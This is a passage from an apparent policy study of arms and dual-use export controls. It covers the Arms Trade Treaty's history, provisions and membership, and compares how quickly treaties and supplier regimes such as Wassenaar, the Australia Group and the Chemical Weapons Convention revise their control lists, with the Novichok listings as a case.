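Such a treaty would have done nothing to satisfy India or Pakistan, but it would have given the members a legal claim in cases like Condor II. They probably had no such treaty mainly because their governments wanted secrecy and disliked supervision. Bowen considers an enforcement agency unrealistic for a voluntary arrangement that governments had negotiated in secret. If the State Department officer's memory is right, the Europeans also feared another CoCom. Three of the seven governments would not announce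 that they had joined, so they are unlikely to have wanted a ratification debate. This explanation is an inference, because the only treaty proposal anyone recalls from the talks was Perle's, which he had modelled on the NPT.

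## The Arms Trade Treaty, where states chose the treaty form

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) is the only global treaty that sets common rules for exporting conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. It had 118 parties in August 2026. Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is a political commitment, also belong to the ATT, so they have chosen a treaty for some export rules and a political commitment for others.

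### The conventions of 1919 and 1925

Governments had tried twice before to regulate the arms trade by treaty. In September 1919, with large stocks of weapons left over from the First World War, they signed a convention at Saint-Germain-en-Laye. It would have allowed exports of military weapons only under license and only to the governments of participating states, and kept most arms out of large parts of Africa and the Middle East.

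The United States signed the convention but refused to ratify it. It objected to the convention's links with the League of Nations, which it had not joined, and to giving up sales to Latin American governments that had not joined the convention. Britain, France and other producers would not restrain their firms while American firms stayed free to sell, so the convention never took practical effect.

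States tried again at a conference in Geneva in 1925, with a text that met some of the American objections. The convention would have required governments to license arms exports and publish statistics on them, but it needed 14 ratifications and never entered into force. Countries that bought their weapons abroad complained that the statistics would expose their armaments, while countries that made their own could still arm themselves in secret.

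The same conference produced the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare, which did enter into force and still applies. Governments in 1925 were evidently willing to ratify a treaty about weapons, but less willing to give up sales or reveal purchases when their rivals might not do the same.

### Why campaigners wanted a treaty

During the Cold War, states developed legal bans on transferring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but made no such progress on conventional arms, according to the United Nations' short legal history, *Arms Trade Treaty*. The idea revived in the 1990s, and Abramson's *Special Report* traces the treaty to civil society groups and Nobel laureates in that decade. The campaigners drafted a framework convention, but governments took little interest until Costa Rica and Britain began promoting the idea (Small Arms Survey 2014). The British foreign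 secretary, Jack Straw, announced his government's support in September 2004.

The campaigners wanted a public rule they could hold governments to, so a confidential or deniable promise would have been useless. *About the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT)*, by Control Arms, the coalition that led the campaign, describes the treaty as a "global norm against which states' practice will be measured". The campaigners also needed far more countries to join than a supplier regime does, because dozens of states make rifles and ammunition, and weapons often reach war zones through brokers and ports in countries that make none.

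Britain's interest was probably partly commercial. Its firms already faced export rules, so a treaty might hold foreign competitors to similar ones.

Speier's objections to a missile treaty applied less to the ATT. It does not require buyers to give up anything, so they had no reason to demand technology in return. Its preamble, as published by the UK government (2015), affirms respect for states' "legitimate interests" in acquiring arms for self-defence and peacekeeping, and in producing and exporting them. The treaty also leaves every licensing decision to the exporting state, so it needs no central authority of the kind Speier feared. Because it did not replace Wassenaar, suppliers could accept it and still keep their own lists and private exchanges.

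### From consensus to a vote

Supporters of the treaty submitted a resolution to the UN General Assembly on 18 October 2006, and the Assembly passed it that December by 153 votes to 1, with 24 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against. President Obama's administration reversed this position in 2009, on the condition that the negotiating conference decide by consensus, which would give every state, including the United States as the largest arms exporter, a veto over the text.

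Reaching Critical Will's *Arms Trade Treaty* lists four preparatory meetings between July 2010 and February 2012, followed by a four-week conference in July 2012. On the last day of the conference, the United States asked for more time, and Russia and several other states then did the same. The day before, 51 American senators had written to Obama that they would oppose any treaty that restricted Americans' gun rights.

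A second conference opened on 18 March 2013. During it, the US Senate voted 53 to 46 for a budget amendment against joining the treaty. Approving a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators voting. The conference president circulated a final text on 27 March in the United Nations' *Draft decision* (2013), and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it the next day.

This time the supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which could decide by majority. On 2 April the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, as Abramson reports. The United States voted in favour. Iran, North Korea and Syria voted against, and China, India, Russia, Egypt and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

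The vote bypassed the veto without binding the three objectors, since it only opened the treaty for states to join. The nuclear suppliers did not have this option in 1975, because a text adopted over French objections would not have stopped French sales. The ATT's sponsors accepted that some large exporters would stay outside, at least at first. The treaty needed ratification by any 50 states to enter into force, so no single exporter could hold it up as the United States had in the 1920s. It took effect on 24 December 2014, about eight years after the first resolution and 20 months after the vote.

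### What the treaty prohibits and what it leaves to judgement

Article 6 bans some transfers outright. A party may not approve a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or its obligations under other treaties. It also may not approve one if it knows at the time that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. This knowledge test is demanding, because a government that approves a transfer while only suspecting such use has not clearly broken the rule.

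If Article 6 does not ban an export, the exporting state must assess its risks under Article 7. It considers whether the weapons would contribute to or undermine peace and security, and whether they could be used to commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organized crime. It must also consider the risk of serious violence against women and children. It then considers whether it could reduce these risks, for example by agreeing on safeguards with the buyer. If there is still an "overriding risk" of one of these harms, it must refuse the export.

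Suppose a government wants 5,000 rifles for a police force that has shot protesters. If there is no embargo and the exporter does not know that officers would use these rifles for crimes covered by Article 6, that article does not prohibit the sale. Two exporters could then reach different decisions under Article 7 and both claim to have followed the treaty. One might refuse because of the force's record. The other might approve the sale because it thinks a stronger police force would help keep the peace, or because the buyer has promised human rights training.

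The word "overriding" makes this easier, since it suggests that a benefit to peace might outweigh a serious risk. New Zealand declared on ratifying that it would refuse any export with a "substantial" risk, but other parties don't have to read the word that way. In the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), the chair of the EU's arms-export working group contrasts the treaty's test with the "clear risk" test in the EU's binding rules.

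The treaty has no body that reviews licences, and disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agree. The parties accepted binding law, but its test for approving exports leaves them most of the discretion they already had. The missile regime's ban on exporting production facilities is the reverse, strict but not legally binding. This contrast fits Raustiala's idea that states trade off how binding an agreement is against how much it requires of them, but cannot prove it.

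### Eight categories and a slow way to change them

The treaty covers eight categories of weapons:

- battle tanks
- armoured combat vehicles
- large-calibre artillery
- combat aircraft
- attack helicopters
- warships
- missiles and missile launchers
- small arms and light weapons

Exporters must also control ammunition for these weapons, and parts and components if the export would let the buyer assemble the weapons. Some of the treaty's other rules do not cover either. Article 11, on diversion to unauthorized users, does not explicitly cover ammunition. Amnesty International Australia's *Breaking down the Arms Trade Treaty* notes that landmines, cluster bombs and chemical weapons are left to separate treaties.

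Each party must keep a national control list. For the seven major categories, the list's definitions may not be narrower than those the UN Register of Conventional Arms used when the treaty entered into force in 2014. The Register is a voluntary scheme for reporting arms transfers, and if governments later broaden it, the treaty's minimum does not change. A party can add newer weapons to its own list at any time, but other parties need not do the same.

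Naval drones show the drawback. According to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, a British member of an expert group on the Register told the treaty's parties in March 2026 that the warship category did not cover smaller and uncrewed vessels with advanced capabilities. The experts had also disagreed about whether to add supporting systems such as refuelling aircraft, and they produced no concrete changes.

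The parties can change the treaty itself only through Article 20. They could first propose amendments in December 2020, six years after the treaty entered into force, and may now consider them only every three years. They must seek consensus, but as a last resort they can adopt an amendment by three-quarters of the parties voting. If the 91 parties that attended the August 2026 conference all voted, an amendment would need 69 votes. It would then take effect only after a majority of all 118 parties, or 60, had formally accepted it. Even then it would bind only the parties that had accepted it, so a new category could apply to only about half the treaty's parties.

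States could have chosen a faster procedure, since other treaties let parties change technical annexes more quickly. Under this one, no single member can block an amendment, as it could in Wassenaar, but any party that loses the vote can decline the amendment.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The United States signed the treaty in September 2013. President Obama sent it to the Senate only in December 2016, shortly before he left office, and the Senate never voted on ratification. On 18 July 2019, under President Trump, the United States told the UN that it did not intend to become a party. The ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) on the August conference still records that notice. Trump was able to end the commitment without a vote in Congress because the United States had never ratified the treaty.

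China abstained in the 2013 vote but joined the treaty in July 2020, a year after the American notice. By 2026 it sat on the five-state committee that helps oversee the treaty's finances, according to the ATT Management Committee (2026). The treaty and Wassenaar now have different sets of major exporters as members.

| Country | Wassenaar Arrangement | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Signed in 2013, gave notice in 2019 that it would not join |
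| Russia | Member | Never signed |
| India | Member | Never signed |
| Türkiye | Member | Signed but has not ratified |
| China | Not a member | Joined in 2020 |
| Britain, France and Germany | Members | Parties |

Thirty-seven of Wassenaar's 42 members took part in the August 2026 ATT conference as parties, based on the attendance list in the ATT Secretariat's report. The exceptions were the United States, Russia, India, Türkiye and Ukraine. Suppliers in general therefore do not oppose treaties on the arms trade. But these five include the largest exporter and another leading one, which limits how much of the trade the treaty can cover.

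Buyers are also divided. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano 2026) reports that 60% of all states are parties and another 13% have signed without ratifying. About 93% of European states belong, but only 23% of Asian ones. India, a major importer, complained before the 2013 vote that exporters could use the treaty to cancel sales without consequences. India had called for an inclusive arrangement on missiles, but an open negotiation on conventional arms did not win its support.

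Some states have stayed out for more ordinary reasons. The ATT Working Group on Treaty Universalization's *Co-Chairs' Report to CSP12* (2026) describes how the Philippines, which has since joined, faced problems with legislative timing and worries in its arms industry about compliance. In East Africa, officials from a regional small-arms body at first encountered hesitation over reporting and national security. Only two of that body's 15 members are parties to the treaty.

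Countries' ratification rules differ in how much work they require beforehand. Gambia joined before its laws complied with the treaty and is still updating them, while Angola wants its laws ready before it ratifies. Membership is still growing slowly. Vanuatu and Ecuador joined in the year before the August 2026 conference. Ecuador, like China, had abstained in the 2013 vote to adopt the treaty.

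### Reports, unpaid bills and effects

Parties must report their arms exports and imports by 31 May each year. According to the latest figures in *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026), 61% of the 115 parties due to report for 2025 had done so by 27 August 2026. This share will probably rise because many governments file late. The share for 2021, for example, rose from 62% to 72% over the following years.

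By March 2026, 68% of parties had reported for 2024, compared with 63% for the earlier year at the same stage, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026). Much of the shortfall comes from newer parties, many of which lack an established control system. Among the 61 states that had owed a report for 2015, the rate was 83%. Overall, 63% of parties had submitted every report they owed.

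Parties must also submit an initial report describing their control systems. Nijs counts 94 submitted out of 116 due, which is 81%, although his slide gives 85%. Parties have updated only eight of them.

Many states also pay their contributions late. The treaty's 2026 budget was about $1.28 million. By 18 May 2026, 61 of the 138 states billed still owed money and the other 77 had paid about $1.14 million, according to the ATT Secretariat (2026). This suggests that the states with larger bills mostly pay. An undated ATT Secretariat presentation, apparently from 2025, put total arrears at $363,530, more than a quarter of a year's budget. In August the parties warned that unpaid contributions put future meetings at risk.

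It is harder to establish whether the treaty has changed who sells weapons to whom. Amnesty predicted that the ban in Article 6 would "undoubtedly" save thousands of lives. A simple comparison of exports by parties and non-parties could not test this, because the states that joined early often had strict rules already. Arms sales also rise and fall with wars and military budgets. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, when the August conference included a session on evaluating the treaty's impact (ATT Secretariat, *Future-Proofing the Arms Trade Treaty*, 2026).

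There is better evidence that the treaty has helped countries build control systems. A fund set up under it has paid for 119 national projects. El Salvador, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo are drawing up consolidated control lists. These changes are useful, but none of the three countries is a major arms exporter. Many parties still lack a complete control list more than a decade after the treaty entered into force.

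The evidence on existing licences is less promising. Article 7(7) encourages a government to reassess an export it has approved if it later learns something relevant. Control Arms raised this at the March 2026 meeting, using the war in Sudan as its example, and argued that open-ended licences were inconsistent with the rule. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation records that nobody else spoke on the subject. Several delegations discussed Sudan under another agenda item, and some described how they investigate suspected diversion there.

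### How the treaty scores

The ATT supports some of the claims for political commitments better than others.

| Claim about political commitments | Evidence from the ATT |
|---|---|
| They avoid ratification | Supports the claim, since the US Senate would not approve the treaty and 24 other signatories have yet to ratify |
| They allow quick list revision | Supports the claim, though the drafters could have chosen a faster procedure |
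| They protect confidentiality | Mostly against the claim, since parties can keep reports and discussions private |
| They keep membership flexible | Mixed, since parties cannot pick new members but could start without the holdouts |
| They offer deniability | Partly supports the claim, since parties cannot deny their duty but can argue that a sale met it |
| They are less durable | Unclear, since the treaty has survived but there is little evidence that it restrains major exporters |
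| They lack legitimacy | Partly supports the claim, since the treaty has far more members than Wassenaar but many large buyers reject it |

The result on confidentiality is perhaps the most surprising, because campaigners promoted the treaty as a way to open up the arms trade. Governments restricted 31% of the reports they submitted to other parties, and that share has been rising. They also have a closed forum where parties and signatories discuss cases of diversion. But governments do not necessarily share secrets when the treaty allows them to. The treaty's website has a restricted platform for exchanging information, and according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting, nobody has ever used it for that purpose.

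The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution *The Arms Trade Treaty* notes that any state that had not signed the treaty could still accede. The parties therefore could not have made China change its export policy before joining, as the MTCR's members could with applicants to their regime. Open membership also lets buyers and small states speak in the meetings and vote on amendments. The ATT Secretariat's list of observers in August 2026 includes both Amnesty International France and the lobbying arm of America's National Rifle Association.

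Durability is the hardest item to assess. The treaty kept operating after the United States repudiated its signature, and new members continued to join. But a party can withdraw on 90 days' notice, so the legal form does little to stop a government from leaving. The weak reporting record suggests that a legal duty alone does not make governments file their reports.

### Weapons and dual-use lists

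The Arms Trade Treaty covers conventional arms, which are easier to define in law than dual-use technology. A battle tank is recognizable, and a definition from 2014 still describes most tanks. Dual-use entries depend on technical thresholds, such as wavelength or precision. According to Brockmann, regimes set these thresholds to catch the most relevant transfers while limiting the harm to members' competitiveness. As civilian products improve, an old threshold can start to catch ordinary goods or miss new dangerous ones. A treaty that listed such thresholds would need frequent amendment or a technical body with the power to change them.

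The two kinds of control also involve different judgements. Under the ATT, officials mainly ask what a buyer, often an army or police force, will do with a weapon. Officials who license dual-use exports often must decide whether a private company will use a machine for the civilian purpose it has declared. They may rely on intelligence about procurement networks that they would not want to discuss with 118 governments. Fewer countries make the most advanced dual-use equipment, so a small group can control much of its supply, which it could not do with rifles.

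Some ATT delegates have begun to raise dual-use technology and the blurring of civilian and military uses. Others replied at the March 2026 meeting that small arms, parts and components remained the priority for many states.

The treaty's parties often turn to the supplier regimes for detailed lists. Saferworld, a British organization that helps governments implement the treaty, recommends adopting established international control lists. At their August conference, which the Wassenaar Arrangement attended as an observer, the parties asked their working group to continue discussing national lists while taking the existing regimes' lists into account. The NPT and the Zangger Committee have a similar division of labour. The ATT shows that many suppliers will accept a binding duty to assess their exports, but they have not yet agreed to put a detailed technical list into a treaty.

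## Does the political form make control lists faster to revise?

The parties to the Arms Trade Treaty can amend it only every three years, and a change then binds only the governments that formally accept it. Supporters of the supplier regimes point out that regime members can rewrite a control list at a meeting. But before a new entry can stop a shipment, governments must agree on the wording, the change must come into force between them, which under some treaties means waiting for ratifications, and each government must write the entry into its own law. Legal form directly affects how the change comes into force, but its effect on the other two stages is much less obvious.

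### CoCom's reviews

CoCom was a political commitment, and it revised its lists slowly. The OTA's chapter on CoCom, *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, records reviews in 1954, 1958, 1961, 1964, 1967, 1971 and 1974–75, or about one every three to four years. Because the lists were secret, Cupitt and McIntyre had to estimate the number of embargoed items from sources such as interviews and national lists that some members published.

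| Date | Items on the embargo list |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| March 1958 | 181 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| September 1972 | 151 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

The list more than tripled in 26 months around the start of the Korean War, before the first of these reviews. In 1954 and again in 1958, members cut it by about a third within a few months. They could evidently move fast when they agreed about the threat or wanted more trade. The number of items changed little after 1965, but item counts don't reflect many of the revisions. In 1978 the US administration said that most changes in a review modernized technical descriptions.

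The review that began in 1979 had a fixed timetable. Members submitted proposals at least four months before the review and counterproposals preferably 45 to 60 days before it. They then negotiated in two rounds. The agreed list took effect 60 days later, so a political commitment can include a waiting period too. Some of the delay arose because the Washington offices that prepared American positions tended to disband between reviews.

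CoCom could tolerate an outdated list because its members met every week to consider exceptions for individual sales. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. In 1978 members approved 1,035 exceptions, almost half for the United States, whose firms led the world in computers. Each exception needed unanimous approval, so making up for slow list revision this way took a great deal of casework.

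### Wassenaar's yearly cycle

Wassenaar revises its lists every year. In the cycle that Evans described in 2014, governments upload their proposals to a secure system in early March. The proposal form has 13 sections, which cover questions such as whether countries outside the group sell the item and whether governments can realistically control it. In June the Expert Group meets for two weeks, sorts the proposals (about 60 in an average year) and polls the members on each one. Specialists negotiate over the summer and meet again in the autumn, and the plenary decides in December. If a proposal is still under discussion after three years, an unwritten rule requires its sponsor to withdraw and rewrite it.

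The international part of the cycle therefore takes about nine months at best. Countries that use the Wassenaar list directly can apply a change at once, but others need almost a year to translate it or fit it into their own list. Evans concluded that the whole process takes at least a year and often much longer.

This delay made it hard to set limits for computers. CoCom had defined a controlled computer by its "composite theoretical performance", a measure that officials invented for the purpose and no company used. Manufacturers had to run special tests to find out whether they needed a licence. Wassenaar inherited the measure, and in the 1990s a new limit took around two years to go from proposal to national rules. Computers were likely to double in speed over that time, so members had to guess where to set the limit.

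The other regimes change their lists less often, although their legal form is the same. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group began a full review in 2010, its main list had been largely unchanged since the 1970s and its dual-use list since the 1990s. The review took three years and nine official sessions of about a week each. Members made about 120 proposals and approved 54. The missile regime and the Australia Group usually consider at most about a dozen proposals a year.

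Wassenaar probably revises its list more because its members put more work into the process, including about six weeks of talks a year, and because the list covers more fast-moving technology. Even so, any member can block changes. Evans reports that several states have vetoed every change in a given year to make a wider political point, and Russia's war in Ukraine has made agreement harder since 2022.

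### How two lists dealt with Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty, and the Australia Group, a political commitment, both changed their lists after the same event, so the two can be compared fairly closely. On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

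The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties and lists particular chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1, the strictest, is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. Parties must declare their work with these chemicals and accept inspections. No Novichok nerve agent was on the schedules in 2018. Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not ask for a listing because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and publicizing a new class of weapon, according to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020). The amendment procedure therefore did not cause those years of delay.

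Amending the convention's main text is very hard, since a single vote against is enough to defeat an amendment. But the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* lets the parties change the schedules without ratification:

1. A party sends its proposal to the head of the organization that runs the convention, who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation.
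3. If the council recommends the change, it passes unless a party objects within another 90 days.
4. If a party does object, the conference of all parties decides at its next session.
5. An approved change takes effect for every party 180 days after formal notice, unless the council or the conference sets another period.

The first two periods overlap, so an unopposed proposal that used every day allowed would take 360 days. An objection delays a change but does not defeat it. If the conference cannot reach consensus, the convention lets it decide by a two-thirds majority, and no party can opt out of the result.

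The decisions reproduced in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) show how this worked. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of Novichoks on 16 October 2018, more than seven months after the attack. The council recommended the change 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. If Russia had not objected in April, the listing would have passed in the middle of that month and taken effect around October 2019.

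Russia had made a rival proposal in five parts, which the council did not recommend because members disagreed about the fifth. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Russia then suggested merging the two proposals, but the three sponsors insisted on separate votes. In September Russia dropped the disputed part, and the possibility of losing a vote may have encouraged it to do so. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about eight months later than they would have without the objection.

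The Australia Group controls the ingredients for such agents, not the agents themselves. Its members met on 6 February 2020, and on 28 February the Australia Group (2020) announced that it would list Novichok precursors. It added 24 chemicals, but Costanzi Research notes that the list already covered the phosphorus-containing precursors for some Novichoks, because older nerve agents use the same ones. The group apparently used a silence procedure, under which a text passes unless a member objects by a deadline. The third step of the convention's process works in much the same way.

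| Stage | Chemical Weapons Convention (nerve agents) | Australia Group (precursors) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proposal | 16 October 2018 | Not announced |
| Agreement | 27 November 2019 | Announced 28 February 2020 |
| In force between governments | 7 June 2020 | No separate step |

The Australia Group finished revising its list just over three months after the convention's parties had agreed, but almost two years after the attack. Evans explains that the group usually lets the convention's parties act first. It might go ahead if timing is important and they cannot agree, but it did not list the 24 precursors while Russia was holding up the convention decision. Its task was also easier because the convention's parties had already settled which agents to list.

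The bigger difference was that Russia does not belong to the Australia Group. If it did, it could have used the consensus rule to block the listing of the precursors permanently, whereas under the treaty it could only delay the listing of the agents. A small group of friendly governments can decide quickly by consensus, but majority voting in a treaty makes it harder for a hostile member to block a decision.

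The frequency of changes is stronger evidence that the political form makes lists faster to revise. The Australia Group changed its lists almost every year between 2002 and 2014, while the Novichok decision was the first change to the convention's schedules since it opened for signature in 1993. But the convention's parties have less need to update the schedules, because the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. Using a Novichok was therefore already illegal in 2018, and the late listing delayed only declarations and inspections. The regimes' catch-all controls likewise let a government stop a suspicious shipment of goods that are not yet listed.

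### National law

Governments then had to change their own rules, which sometimes took longer than the international negotiations. The United States was fairly quick with the precursors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020) took effect on 17 June, 110 days after the group's announcement. But in 2014 the same office was still adding a Nuclear Suppliers Group decision from 2005. Both decisions were political commitments, so the urgency of the subject and the office's workload probably mattered more than legal form.

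The European Union took about nine and a half months. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) is dated 7 October, but it did not enter into force until 15 December, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Amended EU Control List of Dual-Use Items in force* (2020). The European Parliament and the member governments normally have two months to object to this kind of regulation, which probably explains most of the gap. The regulation also covered changes the regimes had made during 2019, so some entries had waited more than a year.

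The Commission can move faster for a particular group of items. In July 2022, the Australia Group agreed on further changes, partly to control items usable in biological weapons. The Commission's previous update had covered only the regimes' decisions of 2021, and it prepared an extra amendment for the July changes (European Commission, 2023). It adopted the amendment on 23 February 2023, about seven months after the group's decision, according to WorldECR's *2022 Exceptional Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2023). The changes included new entries for several marine toxins.

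The EU uses the same procedure whether a change to its control list comes from a regime or a treaty, so neither source has an obvious speed advantage at this stage. The European Commission (2025) explains that it can update the list to match commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes or by ratifying treaties.

Canada co-sponsored the Novichok proposal but was slow to change its own rules. It added the agents to its export controls in 2021. The *Order Amending the Import Control List* (Canada Gazette, 2022) extended Canada's import controls to them only on 24 June 2022, two years after the treaty change took effect. The government expected no applications to import them, so it may have seen little need to hurry. Canada's treaty series lists the change as coming into force for Canada in February 2021, although Article XV sets a single date for all parties.

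Parliament took longer still, because Canada's law implementing the convention contained a copy of the original schedules. Global Affairs Canada's *Government of Canada amends Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2020) announced a fix on 10 March 2020. Two bills failed to become law, and the House of Commons did not debate the third on second reading until 15 December 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act*. The third bill passed, and the Minister of Justice's text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995) shows a last amendment on 20 June 2024, presumably this one.

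The delay in Parliament did little practical harm. The act already gave the convention precedence over any conflicting provision, and the government said the act's ban on unauthorized production and possession had covered the new agents since June 2020. The bill deleted the act's outdated copy of the schedules, so Parliament will not have to update the act each time they change. Countries can also apply a regime's list directly instead of copying it into their laws, as some already do with the Wassenaar list.

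### Treaties that change their lists without ratification

Several other treaties have quick-revision procedures, including those on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, trade in endangered species, and safety at sea. Governments ratify each of these three treaties once and accept in advance that later votes can change its technical rules.

| Treaty provision | Vote required | Wait before the change takes effect | Opt-out |
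|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, limits on chemicals already listed | Two-thirds, including majorities of both developing and developed countries, if consensus fails | Normally 6 months after formal notice | None |
| CITES, Appendices I and II | Two-thirds | 90 days after the meeting | Reservation within 90 days |
| Safety of Life at Sea Convention, most technical rules | Two-thirds | Normally at least 18 months after notice | Objection before the acceptance period ends |

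Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, parties can make "adjustments" that tighten the limits on a listed chemical. In September 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, by ten years. The decision came into force the following May without new ratifications.

Adding a new chemical to the protocol's list is much slower, because it requires an amendment and ratification. Parties agreed to add HFCs, another family of refrigerants, in October 2016. That amendment took effect in January 2019 and binds only the countries that have ratified it. The United States did not ratify it until 2022. An export-control treaty with the same procedure would be quick to change a technical threshold but slow to add new kinds of equipment.

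CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, is closer to a supplier regime because governments enforce it through trade permits. Appendix I covers the most threatened species and bars most commercial trade in them, while Appendix II requires permits for trade in other species that need protection. In October 1989 the parties moved the African elephant to Appendix I, effective January 1990. Several southern African countries, including Zimbabwe and Botswana, entered reservations. A country with a reservation is treated as a non-party for trade in that species. The parties have recently met about every three years, so a proposal may wait longer for a meeting than it does to take effect once adopted.

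The shipping convention now uses tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. Its 1960 version required two-thirds of the parties to explicitly accept an amendment, and several amendments were still waiting for enough acceptances when governments replaced the convention in 1974. Under the 1974 version, an amendment to most of the technical rules fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting countries own at least half the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically without the objectors.

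After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to introduce a security code for ships and ports. They adopted the code in December 2002, and it came into force in July 2004, almost three years after the attacks. The Novichok listing took 27 months from the Salisbury attack. Neither change was especially quick, but both avoided the wait for national parliaments to ratify an amendment.

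### How much of the speed comes from legal form

In the Novichok case, the treaty's parties took 407 days to go from the first proposal to a decision, which took effect 193 days later. Only the second period is clearly due to the treaty's legal form, and the parties could have chosen a shorter one. The other treaties have waits of about three months to a year and a half. Compared with a well-designed treaty, a political commitment probably saves months between decision and effect. It saves years only when compared with treaties that require ratification for each change, such as the Arms Trade Treaty.

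The number of members seems to matter less than who they are. The Montreal Protocol has nearly 200 parties and has repeatedly tightened its limits, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with fewer than 50 members, left much of its list unchanged for decades. A small group does save time when its members already agree or it excludes the likely objector. The voting rule matters more when that objector is a member, as Russia is in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

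How governments write the entries affects how often they need to revise them. Two of the new Novichok entries cover large families of chemicals, but a third covers a single compound. Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that someone could avoid this entry by making a closely related compound. That August, attackers poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that the amended schedules did not cover, as a Canadian official later told Parliament. Thresholds for computer chips have a similar problem, since a manufacturer can design a chip just below the limit.

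A treaty could combine a broad technical annex with majority voting and a short wait before changes take effect, but it is less clear that suppliers would accept this for goods they make money from. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to binding changes without an opt-out, but Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no commercial value. The convention's negotiators left out some widely produced precursors that the Australia Group controls. As of 2014, 24 of the group's 63 listed precursors were on none of the convention's schedules.

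Under a treaty, supplier countries might insist on a right to opt out of controls on commercially important goods, as the parties to CITES did for wildlife. But an opt-out could defeat a control if the country using it was one of the few that made the item. Without an opt-out, governments might demand a veto, and the treaty's control list would then be no faster to change than Wassenaar's. The political form may therefore have an indirect advantage, because governments can probably accept frequent changes to commercially important entries more easily when the changes are not legally binding.

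## What did confidentiality and deniability gain and cost?

Supporters of political commitments also value them because they protect secrets that a treaty might expose. A government may want to hide that the group exists, what its control list contains, what members say in meetings, and which licences they have refused. The regimes have hidden these for very different lengths of time.

### What stayed secret, and for how long

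Only the older groups ever hid their existence; Wassenaar has never been secret. CoCom was officially secret until at least May 1951, and the missile regime's founders negotiated in private until they announced it in 1987. Press leaks exposed the nuclear suppliers' meetings in the 1970s, but the group issued no public statement about a meeting until April 1992, according to Stewart.

Most groups hid their control lists only briefly.

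| Group | Members agreed on the list | Outsiders could read it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | November 1949 | Never officially | Until it closed in 1994 |
| Zangger Committee | 1972 | 1974 | About 2 years |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | November 1975 | February 1978 | Over 2 years |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | March 1985 | April 1987 | About 2 years |

Today the regimes publish changes soon after they agree on them, as the Australia Group did with its Novichok precursors.

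Every regime still keeps its deliberations private, and historians wait decades for the records. In May 2009, the State Department released its telegram on the September 1977 nuclear suppliers' meeting. In 2014, the National Security Archive posted an American memorandum on the September 1975 meeting, but officials had deleted the names of countries from it. French law has in practice closed France's nuclear records to researchers indefinitely.

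None of the regimes publishes the individual sales its members have refused.

### A secret list that anyone could work out

CoCom kept its list secret the longest, but much of it was easy to work out. The United States had to publish its own Commodity Control List because American firms had to obey it, and that list distinguished items that all CoCom members controlled from items that only the United States controlled. The *Multilateral Export Control Policy* chapter pointed out in 1979 that a reader could infer CoCom's industrial list by removing the items that only the United States controlled.

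If, for example, the American list covered a computer, a machine tool, a jet engine and a drilling rig, and marked only the drilling rig as a unilateral American control, the other three items would be on the CoCom list. A Soviet trade official could have checked this against the national lists that some other members published, which were virtually identical to CoCom's.

Outsiders could see that an entry on CoCom's lists had changed, but not how the members had reached the decision. CoCom never published the debates in its list reviews, so outsiders could not see who had asked for a change or who had resisted it.

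The secrecy also spared some governments having to defend their membership. France admitted only reluctantly that it belonged to CoCom, and European officials told OTA that Italy was even more reticent, although CoCom's president was Italian. The Italian Communist Party had just won almost a third of the vote.

Other governments could benefit from being open about the list. OTA thought that if China pressed Japan to sell it ships or aircraft with military uses, the CoCom list would give Japan a convenient reason to refuse. That excuse works only if the buyer knows the list exists.

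### How the nuclear guidelines became public

Kissinger had promised France that the nuclear suppliers' meetings would be confidential. But Stewart found that by 1975 members recognized they would have to publish their guidelines in some form, partly because companies could not comply with rules they had not seen. Leaks to the press added to the pressure to publish.

At a London meeting in 1977, the members prioritized finishing their review of the guidelines over publishing them, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912*, a summary of a British file. They agreed to publish that September.

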